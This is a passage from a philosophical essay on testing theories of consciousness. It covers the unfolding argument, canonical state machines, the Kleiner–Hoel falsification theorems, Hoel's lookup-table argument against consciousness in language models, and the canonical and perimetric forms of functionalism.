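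A feedforward copy that covers the original's whole lifetime can be strictly equivalent to it, because real circuits wear out too. If the parity circuit goes blank after $T$ digits, it has the same $2T + 2$ canonical states as its copy. But the canonical machine then includes a countdown to failure, so an otherwise identical circuit that lasts one digit longer has a different canonical machine.

The argument can also do without both infinity and lifetimes, because some behaviours depend only on the recent past. Consider again the row of two cells in which each digit enters the first cell, $a$, and moves on to the second, $b$, whose content the lamp shows. Now recode its states, in the manner of Hanson and Walker, with two new cells $x = a \oplus b$ and $y = b$. Their rules are

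$$x' = i \oplus x \oplus y, \qquad y' = x \oplus y,$$

where $i$ is the new digit, a prime marks the next value, and the lamp shows $y$. Each of the new cells affects itself and the other, so this circuit is recurrent, and IIT's automatic zero does not apply to it. The original row has no loops of any kind. If both start with all cells at 0, they give the same output after every stream, however long. For example, on the stream 110 both lamps go off, on, on.

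A single pair of finite systems with exactly the same complete behaviour, such as this one, is enough to show that the canonical machine does not in general record whether a system contains loops. The finite-horizon problem therefore weakens the broader claim that *every* recurrent system has a finite, loop-free copy that is the same machine.

### Three tollbooths with one state diagram

The unfolded parity chain and the original circuit have different numbers of states. This might suggest that a theorist could recover the wiring from the full state diagram, in which no states are merged, instead of the canonical machine. Albantakis and colleagues test this idea with three versions of the tollbooth.

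Each version has three binary units, whose eight joint states represent the coin count. A coin is an input of 1 and moves the system one step around a cycle of these states, while an input of 0 leaves it where it is. The eighth coin opens the gate. No two states are equivalent, because each needs a different number of further coins to open the gate, so none can be merged and the canonical machine is the full state diagram. All three versions share this diagram, but they encode the states differently, so their units affect one another in different ways.

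Version 4.0 of IIT scores such systems with two numbers. The small φ measures whether the system forms a single whole. The capital Φ measures how much structure that whole has, by adding up the contributions of its "distinctions", which are the causes and effects specified by groups of units, and of the overlaps between them. With the units in state 100, the results are:

| Version | φ of all three units | Φ | Result |
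|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21.01 | One whole with six distinctions and many overlaps |
| 2 | 2 | 3.64 | One whole with fewer distinctions and overlaps |
| 3 | 0 | Low in each part | Two separate smaller systems |

In version 3, one unit affects the other two but they do not affect it, so the three units cannot form a whole. The parts still have some integrated information of their own, which qualifies the idea that cutting feedback makes a system unconscious. Using IIT 3.0, Hanson and Walker concluded in 2019 that every subsystem of a cascade has a Φ of zero. In IIT 4.0, even a single unit can count as a minimal system, so a Φ of zero for the whole does not imply a Φ of zero for every part.

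The numbers matter only to someone who accepts IIT, but the wiring differs whether or not one accepts it. There are $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to assign the eight three-bit codes to the eight states. If we ignore the order of the units and which value of each unit we call 0, 840 remain. Moving every code one place along the cycle changes which code opens the gate but leaves the units' rules the same, so we divide by eight to get at least $840 / 8 = 105$ different sets of rules, all with the same state diagram. The wiring also leaves the choice of gates open. Hanson and Walker note that an engineer can build the same three-bit controller from AND, OR and NOT gates or entirely from NAND gates.

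We have to change a single unit inside such systems to tell them apart. In Hanson and Walker's randomly coded tollbooth, the next coin changes the state from 010 to 101. If we first switch the third bit to 1, the coin changes the state from 011 to 001, so the first bit ends up as 0 instead of 1. In the tollbooth with the nested code, switching the third bit never affects the first.

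## Whether anything but behaviour can test a theory of consciousness (2019 to 2026)

Flipping a bit inside a tollbooth controller shows how its parts affect one another, but not whether the controller is conscious or whether its wiring has anything to do with consciousness. To test a theory that ties consciousness to wiring, researchers need a separate sign of when consciousness is present, and they mostly rely on what people report. Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that this leaves theories like IIT and recurrent processing theory either false or outside science.

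### The unfolding argument

Recurrent processing theory has some apparent support from experiments on vision. When someone consciously sees a figure against a background, activity in the visual cortex rises after about 100 milliseconds, as signals return from higher areas. The rise is absent if a mask hides the figure or the subject is under anaesthesia. Supporters conclude that conscious seeing depends on the returning signals. Doerig and colleagues reject this conclusion on the basis of four premises:

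1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in the study of consciousness these rest on subjective reports.
2. For every recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse.
3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures brain activity or other internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because they are trying to find out how the brain gives rise to consciousness.

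The feedforward copy of a conscious person would describe the figure in the same words as the person. If the copy might be conscious, consciousness doesn't require recurrence and the theory is false. A supporter of the theory could insist that the copy is unconscious, but the only reason to believe this would be the theory itself. No experiment could support it, because the copy passes every test that the person passes.

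The second premise is the claim about unfolding, which for finite copies holds only up to a finite time horizon. The third is hard to deny because it makes an exception for scans, which would easily distinguish the two systems. So the argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which rules out the scan as evidence about consciousness. Doerig and colleagues argue that electrodes and magnetic pulses don't help either, because stimulating a brain is just another way of giving it an input.

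They illustrate the argument with a hypothetical implant. Surgeons replace the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward device that turns the same incoming nerve signals into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient still reports enjoying the sound of rain, whether or not the experience remains. If the brain's sound system is too entangled with other areas to replace separately, surgeons could in principle replace the whole brain.

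The argument also applies to what a system experiences. In a binocular rivalry experiment, each eye receives a different picture and people see only one at a time. Suppose a feedforward network takes part and reports seeing a cat. Engineers could insert a recurrent network with the structure that IIT identifies with the smell of ham and undo its effect on the output, as with the device that raises φ. According to IIT, the system would now smell ham while reporting that it sees a cat.

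Doerig and colleagues accept that φ may track consciousness in people. The skull limits the brain's size, and recurrent circuits usually need fewer neurons than feedforward ones for the same job. Awake brains may have a high φ because they process information efficiently. This would make φ a useful measure of consciousness in human patients, but it would not show that consciousness is identical to φ.

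### Evidence and individuation

The unfolding argument and the canonical machine argument use the same pairs of systems but support opposite approaches. Doerig and colleagues conclude that science must describe consciousness by what it does, because only behaviour supplies independent evidence. But if the canonical machine argument is right, a theorist who thinks that loops matter has to refer to a system's internal structure even to state the theory.

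Both arguments could be sound. Stating a hypothesis about loops may require internal facts, and there may still be no way to find out whether it is true. The arguments would conflict only if every truth about consciousness had to be testable from outside, which neither establishes.

An engineer with a scanner can prove that one box contains a loop and another doesn't, but the fourth premise is about whether anyone can show that the loop affects experience. Replacing the boundary criterion with a finer one would therefore let a theorist state a theory about loops, but the theorist would still have to say what evidence bears on it.

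### Brain measurements and first-person experience

Johannes Kleiner, who works on mathematical approaches to consciousness, disputed the fourth premise in 2020. He argued that the premises would rule out almost every theory of consciousness, including functionalist ones, and that the argument fails once brain measurements are allowed as evidence. In *When philosophical nuance matters* (2023), Usher, Negro and colleagues took up his point that researchers can use a neural marker of consciousness without accepting the theory they are testing.

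They propose two tests, neither of which assumes its own answer, of whether recurrence is necessary and sufficient for human consciousness. To test whether it is necessary, researchers would use magnetic pulses to disrupt recurrent activity in one brain area, in volunteers or in themselves, and note whether the experience changes. If it doesn't, the claim that consciousness requires recurrence loses support. To test whether recurrence is sufficient, they could strengthen recurrent connections in someone in dreamless sleep and see whether dreams begin.

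These are real tests, but they can't separate the loop from what it does. A pulse that disrupts the returning signals also disrupts whatever those signals do, so a global workspace theorist could also expect experience to change. Usher and colleagues accept this and say that they don't mean to decide between functionalism and theories based on a specific neural mechanism. A test that could decide between them would have to remove the loop and keep its function, as the surgeons do with the implant, but then every report stays the same by design. Having the operation herself wouldn't help a researcher decide, because the rest of her brain would receive the same signals as before and form the same judgements about her hearing.

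Naotsugu Tsuchiya and others objected in 2020 that the first premise ignores first-person experience, which a theory of consciousness should explain. Usher and colleagues, who include Tsuchiya, support this with an everyday inference. If an alert person attends to a bright, unmasked shape, we can be confident without asking them or recording anything that they see it, because we know we would. This inference relies on their brain being like ours. For the same reason, Usher and colleagues would trust a report only if the speaker is honest, has intact pathways from experience to speech, and resembles us in brain structure and information processing. A feedforward robot doesn't resemble us in this way. They add that the cerebellum, which is largely feedforward, has no particular role in human consciousness.

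On this view, researchers should build their theories on humans and may have to suspend judgement about very different systems. Usher and colleagues call this the "humility principle". Under this principle, the feedforward copy does not show that IIT is false, because nobody knows that the copy is conscious. But a defender of IIT who adopts the principle cannot claim to know that the copy is unconscious either.

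Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that we can measure first-person experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them. They also argue that IIT undermines itself. Its axioms about what experience is like rest on reports, but if reports can differ from experience as completely as they do in the ham example, we have no reason to trust them. They call the resulting position "dissociative epiphenomenalism", since it makes experience a by-product with no effect on anything we can measure.

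The charge that IIT refutes itself is hasty, because its supporters can say that reports track experience in ordinary brains and fail only in systems built to separate the two. Similarly, fitting one car with a hidden motor that moves the speedometer needle whatever the speed wouldn't make ordinary speedometers unreliable. It is harder to show that reports from ordinary brains are reliable. We can check a speedometer by measuring the car's speed another way, but we have no comparable way to check a report of experience, unless brain measurements can provide one.

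### Pulses, simulations and algorithms

Marius Usher, the lead author of the 2023 paper, had already questioned the second premise in 2021. He described a recurrent network and an apparently equivalent feedforward one that respond differently to perturbations.

If a pulse flips the parity circuit's only memory cell, every later output is wrong, whereas flipping one cell of the three-cell copy makes at most one output wrong, because the error moves along the chain and drops off the end. Doerig and colleagues can answer that the pulse is an input. It affects the circuit just as another 1 would, so a copy that treats each pulse as a 1 and sends it to all its gates will respond as the circuit does until it reaches its horizon. But the experimenter then has to stimulate the copy's whole chain to match a pulse to the circuit's single cell. Whether the two systems pass the same tests depends on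 which places in one correspond to which places in the other, and their responses to ordinary digits don't determine that correspondence.

Usher and colleagues also point out that a recurrent network can stay active without input, as the brain does in dreams. This is less of a problem for unfolding, because a feedforward copy can reproduce the activity if each time step without a stimulus counts as an input, though again only up to its horizon.

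Herzog and colleagues offered a version of the argument without unfolding, in which a computer simulation of a real brain controls a robot. Usher and colleagues note that Block had used a very similar comparison for the opposite purpose. He imagined the population of China simulating a brain, with one person for each neuron and telephone calls in place of nerve signals. His intuition was that this system would feel nothing, which he took as a reason to doubt functionalism. Herzog and colleagues instead see a reason to doubt IIT, because no test separates the simulation from the brain. The match in behaviour doesn't favour either conclusion without one of these further premises.

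According to Doerig and colleagues, functionalist theories escape the unfolding argument because unfolding preserves function. Usher and colleagues disagree. They place a system's algorithm, the steps by which it gets from input to output, between its input-output function and its physical structure. Many algorithms can compute the same function. A trivial way to make a new one is to first add a number to the input and subtract it again. In a less trivial case, one program sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items until the list is in order, while another repeatedly divides the list around a chosen element. Similarly, Block's machine converses by looking up its replies instead of thinking as a person does. If equal behaviour makes it unscientific to prefer one structure to another, it also makes it unscientific to prefer one algorithm to another, as much of cognitive science does.

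In a passage that Usher and colleagues quote, Herzog and colleagues respond that a lookup table also realises a global workspace if we define the workspace functionally. They say that no theorem shows that the same behaviour is possible both with and without a workspace. Whether there is such a theorem depends on how we define a workspace. If a workspace must hold a content and make it available to several other processes, a history table has no workspace, because it has no such processes, and the table's existence proves the theorem. If anything with the right behaviour counts as having a workspace, there can be no such theorem, but workspace theory becomes a form of input-output functionalism.

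### Predictions, inferences and a dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turned the dispute into a general problem about testing. An experiment yields a set of data $o$. Part of it, the prediction data $o_i$, describes the system's internal workings, for example in a brain scan. Another part, the inference data $o_r$, consists of reports or other behaviour. A theory uses the first part to predict which experiences the system might be having, $\mathrm{pred}(o)$. The experimenter uses the second part to infer which experience it is having, $\mathrm{inf}(o)$. The data falsify the theory when

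$$\mathrm{inf}(o) \notin \mathrm{pred}(o).$$

Suppose that a person and their feedforward copy look at a red square and both press the button for red:

| System | Report | Inferred experience | Prediction of IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Red | Red | Red |
| Feedforward copy | Red | Red | None |

The inference is the same for both because it depends only on the button. The two predictions have nothing in common, so at least one must conflict with the inference. Kleiner and Hoel call such a switch a substitution. Unfolding is one way to make it, and replacing the person with a suitably programmed computer is another.

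Kleiner and Hoel's first theorem assumes that internal data can vary freely while the reports stay fixed. It also assumes that the theory is minimally informative, meaning that every set of data has a counterpart for which the theory predicts something entirely different. Then a substitution exists for every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false. They blame the way researchers test theories rather than IIT in particular, since nearly all current theories use internal data.

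The red square example shows that this conclusion goes further than the proof does. If IIT is right about both systems, the inference is wrong about the copy but correct about the person. The proof therefore shows only that each kind of report would mislead us in some system. Kleiner and Hoel's conclusion also requires the assumption that a report is equally trustworthy whatever system gives it.

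They defend that assumption against people who would accept reports only from humans. If nonhuman behaviour carried no weight, an animal's pain behaviour could never count against a theory that denied it was in pain. Researchers also study consciousness in cephalopods such as octopuses, whose nervous systems are very unlike ours. These are good reasons to take animal behaviour seriously, but weaker reasons to extend the same trust to a machine designed to reproduce human reports.

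The second theorem covers theories for which the reports determine the prediction data, so that $o_i = f(o_r)$ for some function $f$. Anyone who knows such a theory and the rule for making inferences can work out on paper whether the theory's predictions will ever conflict with the inferences. Behaviourism is the simplest case, because its prediction restates the inference and no experiment could make the two disagree. A theory that everyone who reports pain feels no pain would fail without an experiment. Kleiner and Hoel think that global workspace theory may also be untestable in this way if it equates consciousness with whatever is available for report.

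A theory might avoid both theorems if its prediction data depended only partly on reports. Kleiner and Hoel call this lenient dependency, and they knew of no theory that had it. In their model, the physical system alone determines both the scan and the report, so experience never affects the data. They therefore also suggest theories in which experience makes a physical difference. Kleiner (2024), in *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, traces the problem to the habit of taking neuroscience's account of the brain as given and adding a theory of consciousness to it. A theory that instead predicted some change in how the brain works when experience is present would give researchers something new to look for.

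### A functionalist reply

Changing a system's internals does not always change what a theory predicts about it. Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, shows this with Hanson and Walker's two tollbooths. The code for state H is 100 in one controller and 111 in the other, but a theory based only on the abstract states makes the same prediction for both. Ganesh calls such theories Level-1 functionalism and proves that no substitution can refute them, because a change that preserves every input and output also preserves the functional states.

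The proof works because Ganesh defines two sets of functional states as having the same structure if they match over all inputs and outputs. The lamp circuit and the four-state parity machine would therefore have the same functional structure. Level-1 functionalism is in effect a theory about the canonical machine, and it is not refuted because it already includes the boundary criterion.

Ganesh argues that the theory isn't trivial, because an output reveals less than the functional state behind it. For example, the tollbooth's barrier is down whether the controller has counted two coins or five. Hoel (2026) objects in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that if Ganesh's predictions must always change together with the inferences, the theory is just input-output functionalism on a larger scale, and no evidence could count against it.

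Ganesh takes the inference data to be particular outputs, which don't determine the functional state, whereas Hoel takes them to be the whole input-output function, which determines the canonical machine. No experimenter observes the whole function, so a theory about the canonical machine does go beyond the evidence from any actual experiment.

Even if we know a system's whole input-output function, a theory's predictions from it can differ from our own inferences. Suppose someone proposes that a conscious system must have at least a billion residual behaviours. A toy that answers every question with "I am conscious" has no more than two. If we believe the toy, we infer that it is conscious, but the theory predicts that it isn't. This conflict would give us a reason to change either the theory or our policy of believing what toys say, even though Kleiner and Hoel could object that we found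 it without doing an experiment. The theory therefore doesn't just restate our inferences.

Hoel has a further theorem for functionalists who think the algorithm matters. Every computable function $f$ has a shortest program, $K(f)$. If a theory distinguishes some program from the shortest one that computes the same function, switching the two creates a mismatch. If it never distinguishes them, its verdicts depend on $f$ alone, and Hoel considers it trivial. The proof would also work with the canonical machine, because it needs only an implementation that is determined by the function alone.

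### From a language model to a lookup table

Hoel's main aim is to show that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not conscious. He considers a basic model with no extra components. Training has fixed its internal settings, and when it receives a text it calculates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. His argument runs as follows:

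1. A lookup table could have the same input-output function as the language model. So could a neural network with a single layer of units between its input and its output.
2. The table has no internal workings that could support a theory on which it is conscious. Such a theory could rely only on the input-output function, which would make it trivial. Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false, so the table is not conscious.
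3. A theory on which the model is conscious and the table is not must rely on something that changes along the way, such as the number of layers. But the behaviour stays the same throughout, so predictions and inferences come apart and the theory fails.
4. A theory on which both are conscious is trivial.
5. No testable theory therefore implies that the language model is conscious, and so it is not.

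Hoel openly assumes that trivial theories are false. Without this assumption, his argument shows at most that no testable theory implies that language models are conscious, which does not rule out that they are.

The second and third steps also conflict. In the third step, a theory fails because it implies that a table that behaves as if it were conscious is not. But according to the second step the table is not conscious, so the theory is right about it and the inference from its behaviour is wrong. Hoel could answer that if behaviour is misleading in the table's case, it is no reason to believe that the model is conscious either. He makes a similar point against people who accept only human reports and yet believe that language models are conscious. His answer would be fair, but it would only remove evidence that the model is conscious, without showing that it isn't.

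Hoel's view is open to the same objection he raises against others. He suggests that a system's explicit claim to be conscious might be the clearest behavioural evidence that it is. Language models can produce such claims, but he thinks they are unconscious.

A theory might count a table as conscious without being trivial. A table that gives outputs must be a physical device, with circuits that find and read the right entry. A theorist could apply IIT to those circuits and reach different verdicts on two devices that store the same table. Someone else might hold that a table compiled from McDermott's model of Aunt Bertha preserves something of her mind, but that an identical table that arose by chance does not. Both theories may be wrong, but neither relies on the input-output function alone.

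D'Costa, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, also begins with the difference between an abstract table and a device. The example is Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes. It has a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and can handle texts of up to 2,048. A table would need a row for every possible text and, in each row, a probability for every token. D'Costa's figure for its size corresponds to eight bytes per probability:

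$$50{,}688^{2048} \times 50{,}688 \times 8 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{9641} \text{ bytes}.$$

Nobody could build this table, so nobody could observe its behaviour. D'Costa concludes that there is no inference about the table for a theory to contradict. Like Shieber, D'Costa argues from the table's size that any real system with this behaviour must be more than a bare table.

Someone, apparently Hoel, objects in an unsigned reply below the post that a substitute need not be buildable. They argue that if we could clearly define a machine that would refute general relativity, we would start to doubt the theory even if the machine were too big to build. They add that the one-layer network or the shortest program could replace the table.

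The one-layer network may not be easier to build than the table. In the paper, Hoel turns a table into such a network by giving it one unit for each possible input, so the network is also too large to build. Narrower networks may exist, but the theorem that one-layer networks can approximate any function doesn't guarantee a small one. The shortest program would fit on a computer, since it can't be longer than a program that contains the model. But a theorist who thinks the model is conscious might well think the shortest program is conscious too, and nobody knows what that program looks like.

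The comparison with general relativity has a different weakness. To refute the theory, we would have to know that the machine would do something the theory forbids. We already know what the table would do, because by definition it gives the model's outputs. But we don't know whether it would be conscious, and building it wouldn't tell us. The table's size is therefore not the main obstacle to using it as a test.

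### Whether learning offers a way out

A large enough lookup table could also reproduce everything a person would say and do in a lifetime, so Hoel has to explain why his argument doesn't show that people are unconscious. He doubts that anyone could properly define such a substitute for a person, but his main answer is that people never stop learning. On the theories he favours, consciousness requires learning to continue during every experience. He thinks these theories could achieve the lenient dependency that he and Kleiner had looked for.

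Hoel calls a system static if the same input always produces the same output, apart from randomness and internal changes that inputs didn't cause. A static system cannot replace a learner in an experiment that tests learning. Hoel classes the basic language model as static. It seems to remember a conversation only because its input includes the whole conversation each time the user sends a message. He also cites work by O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger, the last of whom helped to devise the unfolding argument. They showed that a static feedforward network cannot copy a recurrent network whose connections change with experience, although many of their proofs assume limited resources.

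But some very simple devices are not static in this sense. Whether the parity lamp is on or off after receiving a 0 depends on the earlier digits, so it counts as a learner. A response table is static, but a history table is not, because its pointer moves with every input. A large enough history table could reproduce everything a person would learn in a finite life, including how they would deal with situations they had never met.

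Hoel says he has excluded only static substitutes, and he allows that others might learn by changing an internal memory. A history table does this when it moves its pointer. If moving a pointer counts as the right kind of learning, a theory based on learning has to treat the table like the person. If consciousness instead requires something more like changing connections between neurons, the theory's prediction changes while the behaviour stays the same, which refutes the theory by Hoel's own standard.

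Whether a language model is static also depends on where we draw the boundary. If we draw it around the model alone, the input is the full text of the conversation, and the model is static. If we draw it around the chatbot and count each new message as an input, the chatbot is not static, because its answer to "What's my name?" depends on whether the user has already told it. Hoel regards the stored conversation as external memory, which amounts to choosing the first boundary.

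Hoel appeals to latent learning, in which a system changes internally without any immediate effect on its behaviour, to show that theories based on learning are not trivial. Two systems could give the same outputs although only one had learned something, so the theory's predictions about them would differ while the inferences drawn from their behaviour would be the same. But Hoel treats this kind of mismatch as a refutation of other theories.

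He could reply that latent learning affects later behaviour. If some further sequence of inputs would reveal it, the two systems have different residual behaviours, and a description of their complete behaviour already includes the difference. If no sequence would reveal it, the learning is like the four-state parity machine's record of the 0s. A theorist who ties consciousness to that kind of learning needs evidence from inside the system, as a supporter of IIT does.

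## Canonical functionalism and the case for letting the boundary decide (May 2026)

Ganesh's functionalism was in effect a theory about the canonical machine, although Ganesh arrived at it while trying to get around a theorem about testing. Kanai and Ma chose the canonical machine deliberately in their May 2026 paper, to answer the objection that a system computes something only relative to someone's description of it.

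### The problem of labels

An engineer may call a voltage "1" and a neuroscientist may call a pattern of activity "red", but the physics is compatible with other labels. Ma and Kanai repeat an extreme example from Alexander Lerchner, in which a trace of voltages is Beethoven's Fifth Symphony under one labelling, the same music backwards and upside down under another, and a series of share prices under a third. If consciousness consisted in running the right computation, and labels settled which computation a system runs, then whether a system was conscious would depend on who was describing it.

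Kanai and Ma accept that labels are conventional but deny that transitions are. Whatever we call the two states of the lamp circuit, a 1 takes the circuit from either state to the other and a 0 leaves it where it is. Residual behaviour therefore picks out states without naming them. Canonical functionalism is the thesis that whatever matters for consciousness in a system's functional organisation is a property of $\mathrm{Can}(S)$. If $C(S, x)$ stands for some consciousness-relevant property of system $S$ in state $x$, such as whether it is conscious or what it experiences, then

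$$C(S, x) = \hat{C}([x]),$$

where $[x]$ is the group of states equivalent to $x$, and $\hat{C}$ is a rule that assigns the property to whole groups. If a state of one system and a state of another have the same residual behaviour, $C$ has the same value for both. Kanai and Ma don't say what the rule is, so their view doesn't tell us which systems are conscious. They don't claim to have proved functionalism either. The formula specifies what a functionalist theory of consciousness would have to be about.

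This removes the labels from the states, but someone still has to choose the inputs and outputs, and adding a second lamp to the four-state parity machine raised the number of canonical states from two to four. Kanai and Ma reply that a theorist may choose the interface but can't then choose which states are equivalent. That is correct, but the choice of interface still affects the answer and needs a justification.

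*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) ties consciousness to the self-maintaining metabolism of living things, but it grants Kanai that causal organisation needs no observer. It quotes his slogan, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." The slogan fits the canonical machine poorly, because that machine is a quotient that keeps the transitions and discards most of the mechanism.

The formula also makes present experience depend on what a system would do later, which is a problem for systems that are about to fail. If the device that can repeat its last 100 digits has an internal fault that will permanently silence it at the next step, all $2^{100}$ arrangements of its cells have the same future, so any that share a present output belong to one canonical state. By the same reasoning, the last experience of a person with an equally certain fatal fault would depend only on their output at that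 moment, whatever their neurons were doing. A defender could idealise the fault away or count more things as outputs, but would need to justify that choice without relying on facts about the system's internals.

### Tables, unfolded systems and the Chinese Room

Kanai and Ma apply their view to three familiar cases and state each verdict as a conditional. A response table will generally fail to realise the canonical machine of a conscious system, but an unlimited history table could. If the canonical machine determines everything relevant to consciousness, a functionalist can't reject the history table merely because it is a table. They add that they are not endorsing the view that tables are conscious.

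If a recurrent system $R$ and an unfolded system $F$ have the same complete behaviour over the relevant interface, then $\mathrm{Can}(R) \cong \mathrm{Can}(F)$, and the loop is not a functional difference between them at this level. Kanai and Ma still hold that recurrence matters to the extent that it contributes properties such as memory, continuity over time and sensitivity to context. If an unfolded system preserves all of these, canonical functionalism treats it as equivalent to the recurrent one.

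The third case is John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols and produces answers that nobody can tell from a Chinese speaker's. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Kanai and Ma consider the whole room, including the person, the rulebook and the stored record of the conversation. If the room can manage only a limited set of exchanges, it imitates only a limited behaviour. But if it realises the complete counterfactual organisation of a system that understands Chinese, a canonical functionalist must credit it with the same functional property. A critic might still deny that the room understands because it has no body, or because nothing connects its symbols to the things they stand for, but must then add that requirement to the theory openly.

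### The individuation argument in full

These verdicts follow from a general limit on what the canonical machine can distinguish. $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ *fixes* a property if any two systems with isomorphic canonical machines both have it or both lack it.

1. According to canonical functionalism, $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ fixes every property that matters for consciousness.
2. Systems with the same complete behaviour have isomorphic canonical machines.
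3. So if $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ fixes a property, two systems with the same complete behaviour cannot differ in it.
4. A recurrent system, a loop-free system and an unlimited history table can have the same complete behaviour.
5. So $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ fixes no property in which these systems differ.
6. They differ in whether their working parts form a loop, in how many parts they have, and in which parts affect which.
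7. So if canonical functionalism is true, none of these differences matters for consciousness in itself.

The second premise is the theorem from the 1950s. The fourth doesn't require an infinite feedforward chain, because the row of two cells and its recurrent recoding are both finite and agree on every stream. An unlimited history table can match them both. The first premise is therefore the one to dispute. An input-output functionalist accepts it and a supporter of IIT rejects it, but both can agree that the argument is valid.

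### What counterfactual behaviour adds

Kanai and Ma argue that their view differs from behaviourism because complete behaviour includes responses to inputs that never arrive. This does separate it from crude behaviourism. An atheist who plays a believer on stage may say everything a believer would say that evening, but would answer differently at home. The actor and the believer can therefore be distinguished by their possible responses.

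However, the systems in the individuation argument would already give the same outputs even for inputs they never receive. Requiring this counterfactual agreement makes it harder for two systems to count as having the same behaviour, but it can't distinguish systems that meet the requirement. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) makes a related point about the origins of computer science. In 1936 Alan Turing showed how to convert any method written in Alonzo Church's formal system into a method for a Turing machine, and the reverse. This proved that the two kinds of method map the same inputs to the same outputs, but it didn't make them the same method. Likewise, a complete counterfactual profile is a list of inputs and outputs, so two systems can share one without using the same method.

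Kanai and Ma say that their view doesn't commit them to treating every behavioural duplicate as conscious. This is true of a duplicate that has only behaved the same way so far. But canonical functionalism does imply that a duplicate is conscious if it shares the complete behaviour of a conscious original. Appealing to counterfactuals doesn't avoid Block's objection either, because the view he attacked was already about a capacity to respond to any input.

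Although $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ is a machine with states, it contains the same information as the list of responses $B$, and so no more about the system's insides. We can build $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ from $B$, and recover $B$ by running $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ on every sequence. Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level of description that each treats as critical, from behaviour, through computation and intrinsic causal structure, to the organism and its environment. Canonical functionalism belongs on the behavioural level, even though a state machine looks like a computational description, because no property of $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ can vary unless complete behaviour varies.

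Kanai and Ma also present their view as a sharper form of organisational invariance. That principle concerns how a system's components affect one another, and the canonical machine has no list of components. But in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) asks only for a level of organisation "fine enough" to determine a system's behavioural dispositions. Taken literally, this allows a description with a single component whose states are the residual behaviours, although Chalmers plainly means something finer, since his argument is mainly about neurons.

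### Loops and workspaces at the boundary

A canonical functionalist who wants to keep a role for recurrence can replace the criterion "this system contains a loop" with "any finite system with this behaviour must contain a loop". $\mathrm{Can}(S)$ determines whether a system meets the second criterion. The parity lamp meets it, and the row of two cells does not. But a recurrence theorist would hardly accept some of the other results. The recurrent recoding of the two-cell row fails although it contains loops, and the unlimited feedforward chain for parity passes although it contains none. The canonical machine preserves what a loop achieves, such as memory, but does not determine whether the system contains a loop.

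A small device shows what happens to a global workspace. It has a light sensor, a sound sensor, a panel that reports what it has detected and an arm that points to the source. At each step, light wins if it is present, and sound wins if it is the only signal. In one version, a single hub stores the winner, and the panel and the arm both read the hub. The other version has no hub, and the panel and the arm each have their own cell and gates for working out the winner. Both versions have the same three canonical states, "light", "sound" and "nothing". The version without a hub could in principle be in a state where its two cells hold different values, but no input sequence leads there, so the quotient discards that state at the start.

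$\mathrm{Can}(S)$ therefore fixes only the result that report and action always agree, not whether one part of the system makes a content available to the others. Real workspace theories require far more than this device provides, but a history table can reproduce a richer workspace's behaviour just as the separate cells reproduce the hub's. Kanai and Ma list global availability among the conditions that a theorist might impose on the canonical structure or on "an appropriately enriched" version of it. To require the hub itself, the theorist needs the enriched version, which Kanai and Ma supplied in June.

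### Mental states between input and output

Some philosophers would accept losing the hub. They hold that a mind's internal states matter for what they do between stimulation and behaviour, so different wiring with the same effects would work equally well. In 1968 David Armstrong described mental states as "apt for the bringing about of behaviour of a certain sort". David Lewis identified them with the states that normally play the relevant causal role in a population. Pelczar defends a successor to these views in a paper accepted by *Synthese*. He posted it two days before Kanai and Ma's paper appeared.

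Pelczar thinks Armstrong and Lewis both tie the mind too closely to what the body does. Suppose surgeons disconnect the brain of a sane man, Joe, and reconnect it to his body so that the same brain activity now produces insane behaviour. His brain hasn't changed, so Joe hasn't gone mad. But his brain had the power to produce such behaviour all along, so on Armstrong's definition he was already mad. Lewis avoids this result by asking what Joe's brain states normally do in other people. But on Lewis's definition, a totally paralysed person who formed by chance from stray atoms and belongs to no wider population has no beliefs, even if their brain is an exact copy of yours.

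Pelczar's alternative, perimetric functionalism, puts the boundary at the surface of the brain, with sensory neurons as the input surface and motor neurons as the output surface. On this view, believing that voles are mammals means having a brain with the right activity at these surfaces and the right dependence of output on earlier input. Joe's surfaces are the same before and after the operation, so he keeps his beliefs. Blockhead, a human body run by Pelczar's spreadsheet workbook, has the same surface properties as a person and therefore the same beliefs. Pelczar makes a weaker claim about experience. He doesn't think experiences are physical properties, but he argues that laws of nature tie them to input-output properties, so any brain with your input-output properties would have experiences like yours.

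Pelczar describes the brain's dispositions one step at a time, in the form "if the input surface were now in this state, the output surface would next be in that one". At a single moment, these dispositions don't capture differences that affect only later outputs. In a row of three cells with a lamp on the third, the contents 100 and 000 give the same next output whatever digit arrives, but different outputs one step later. Similarly, an intention to mention something in five minutes might make no difference to the next movement of the tongue. Pelczar's account therefore needs the whole residual behaviour, which is how Kanai and Ma define a state.

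### The causal and evolutionary arguments

Pelczar's first argument has two premises. The first, which he regards as a platitude, is that our cognitive features are the ones primarily responsible for the behaviour that we take as evidence of a mind, and for our dispositions to behave that way. The second is that the features primarily responsible for that behaviour and those dispositions are input-output features of the brain. He concludes that our cognitive features are input-output features. By "primarily responsible" he means that the features are typically the immediate causes of the behaviour and directly sustain the dispositions.

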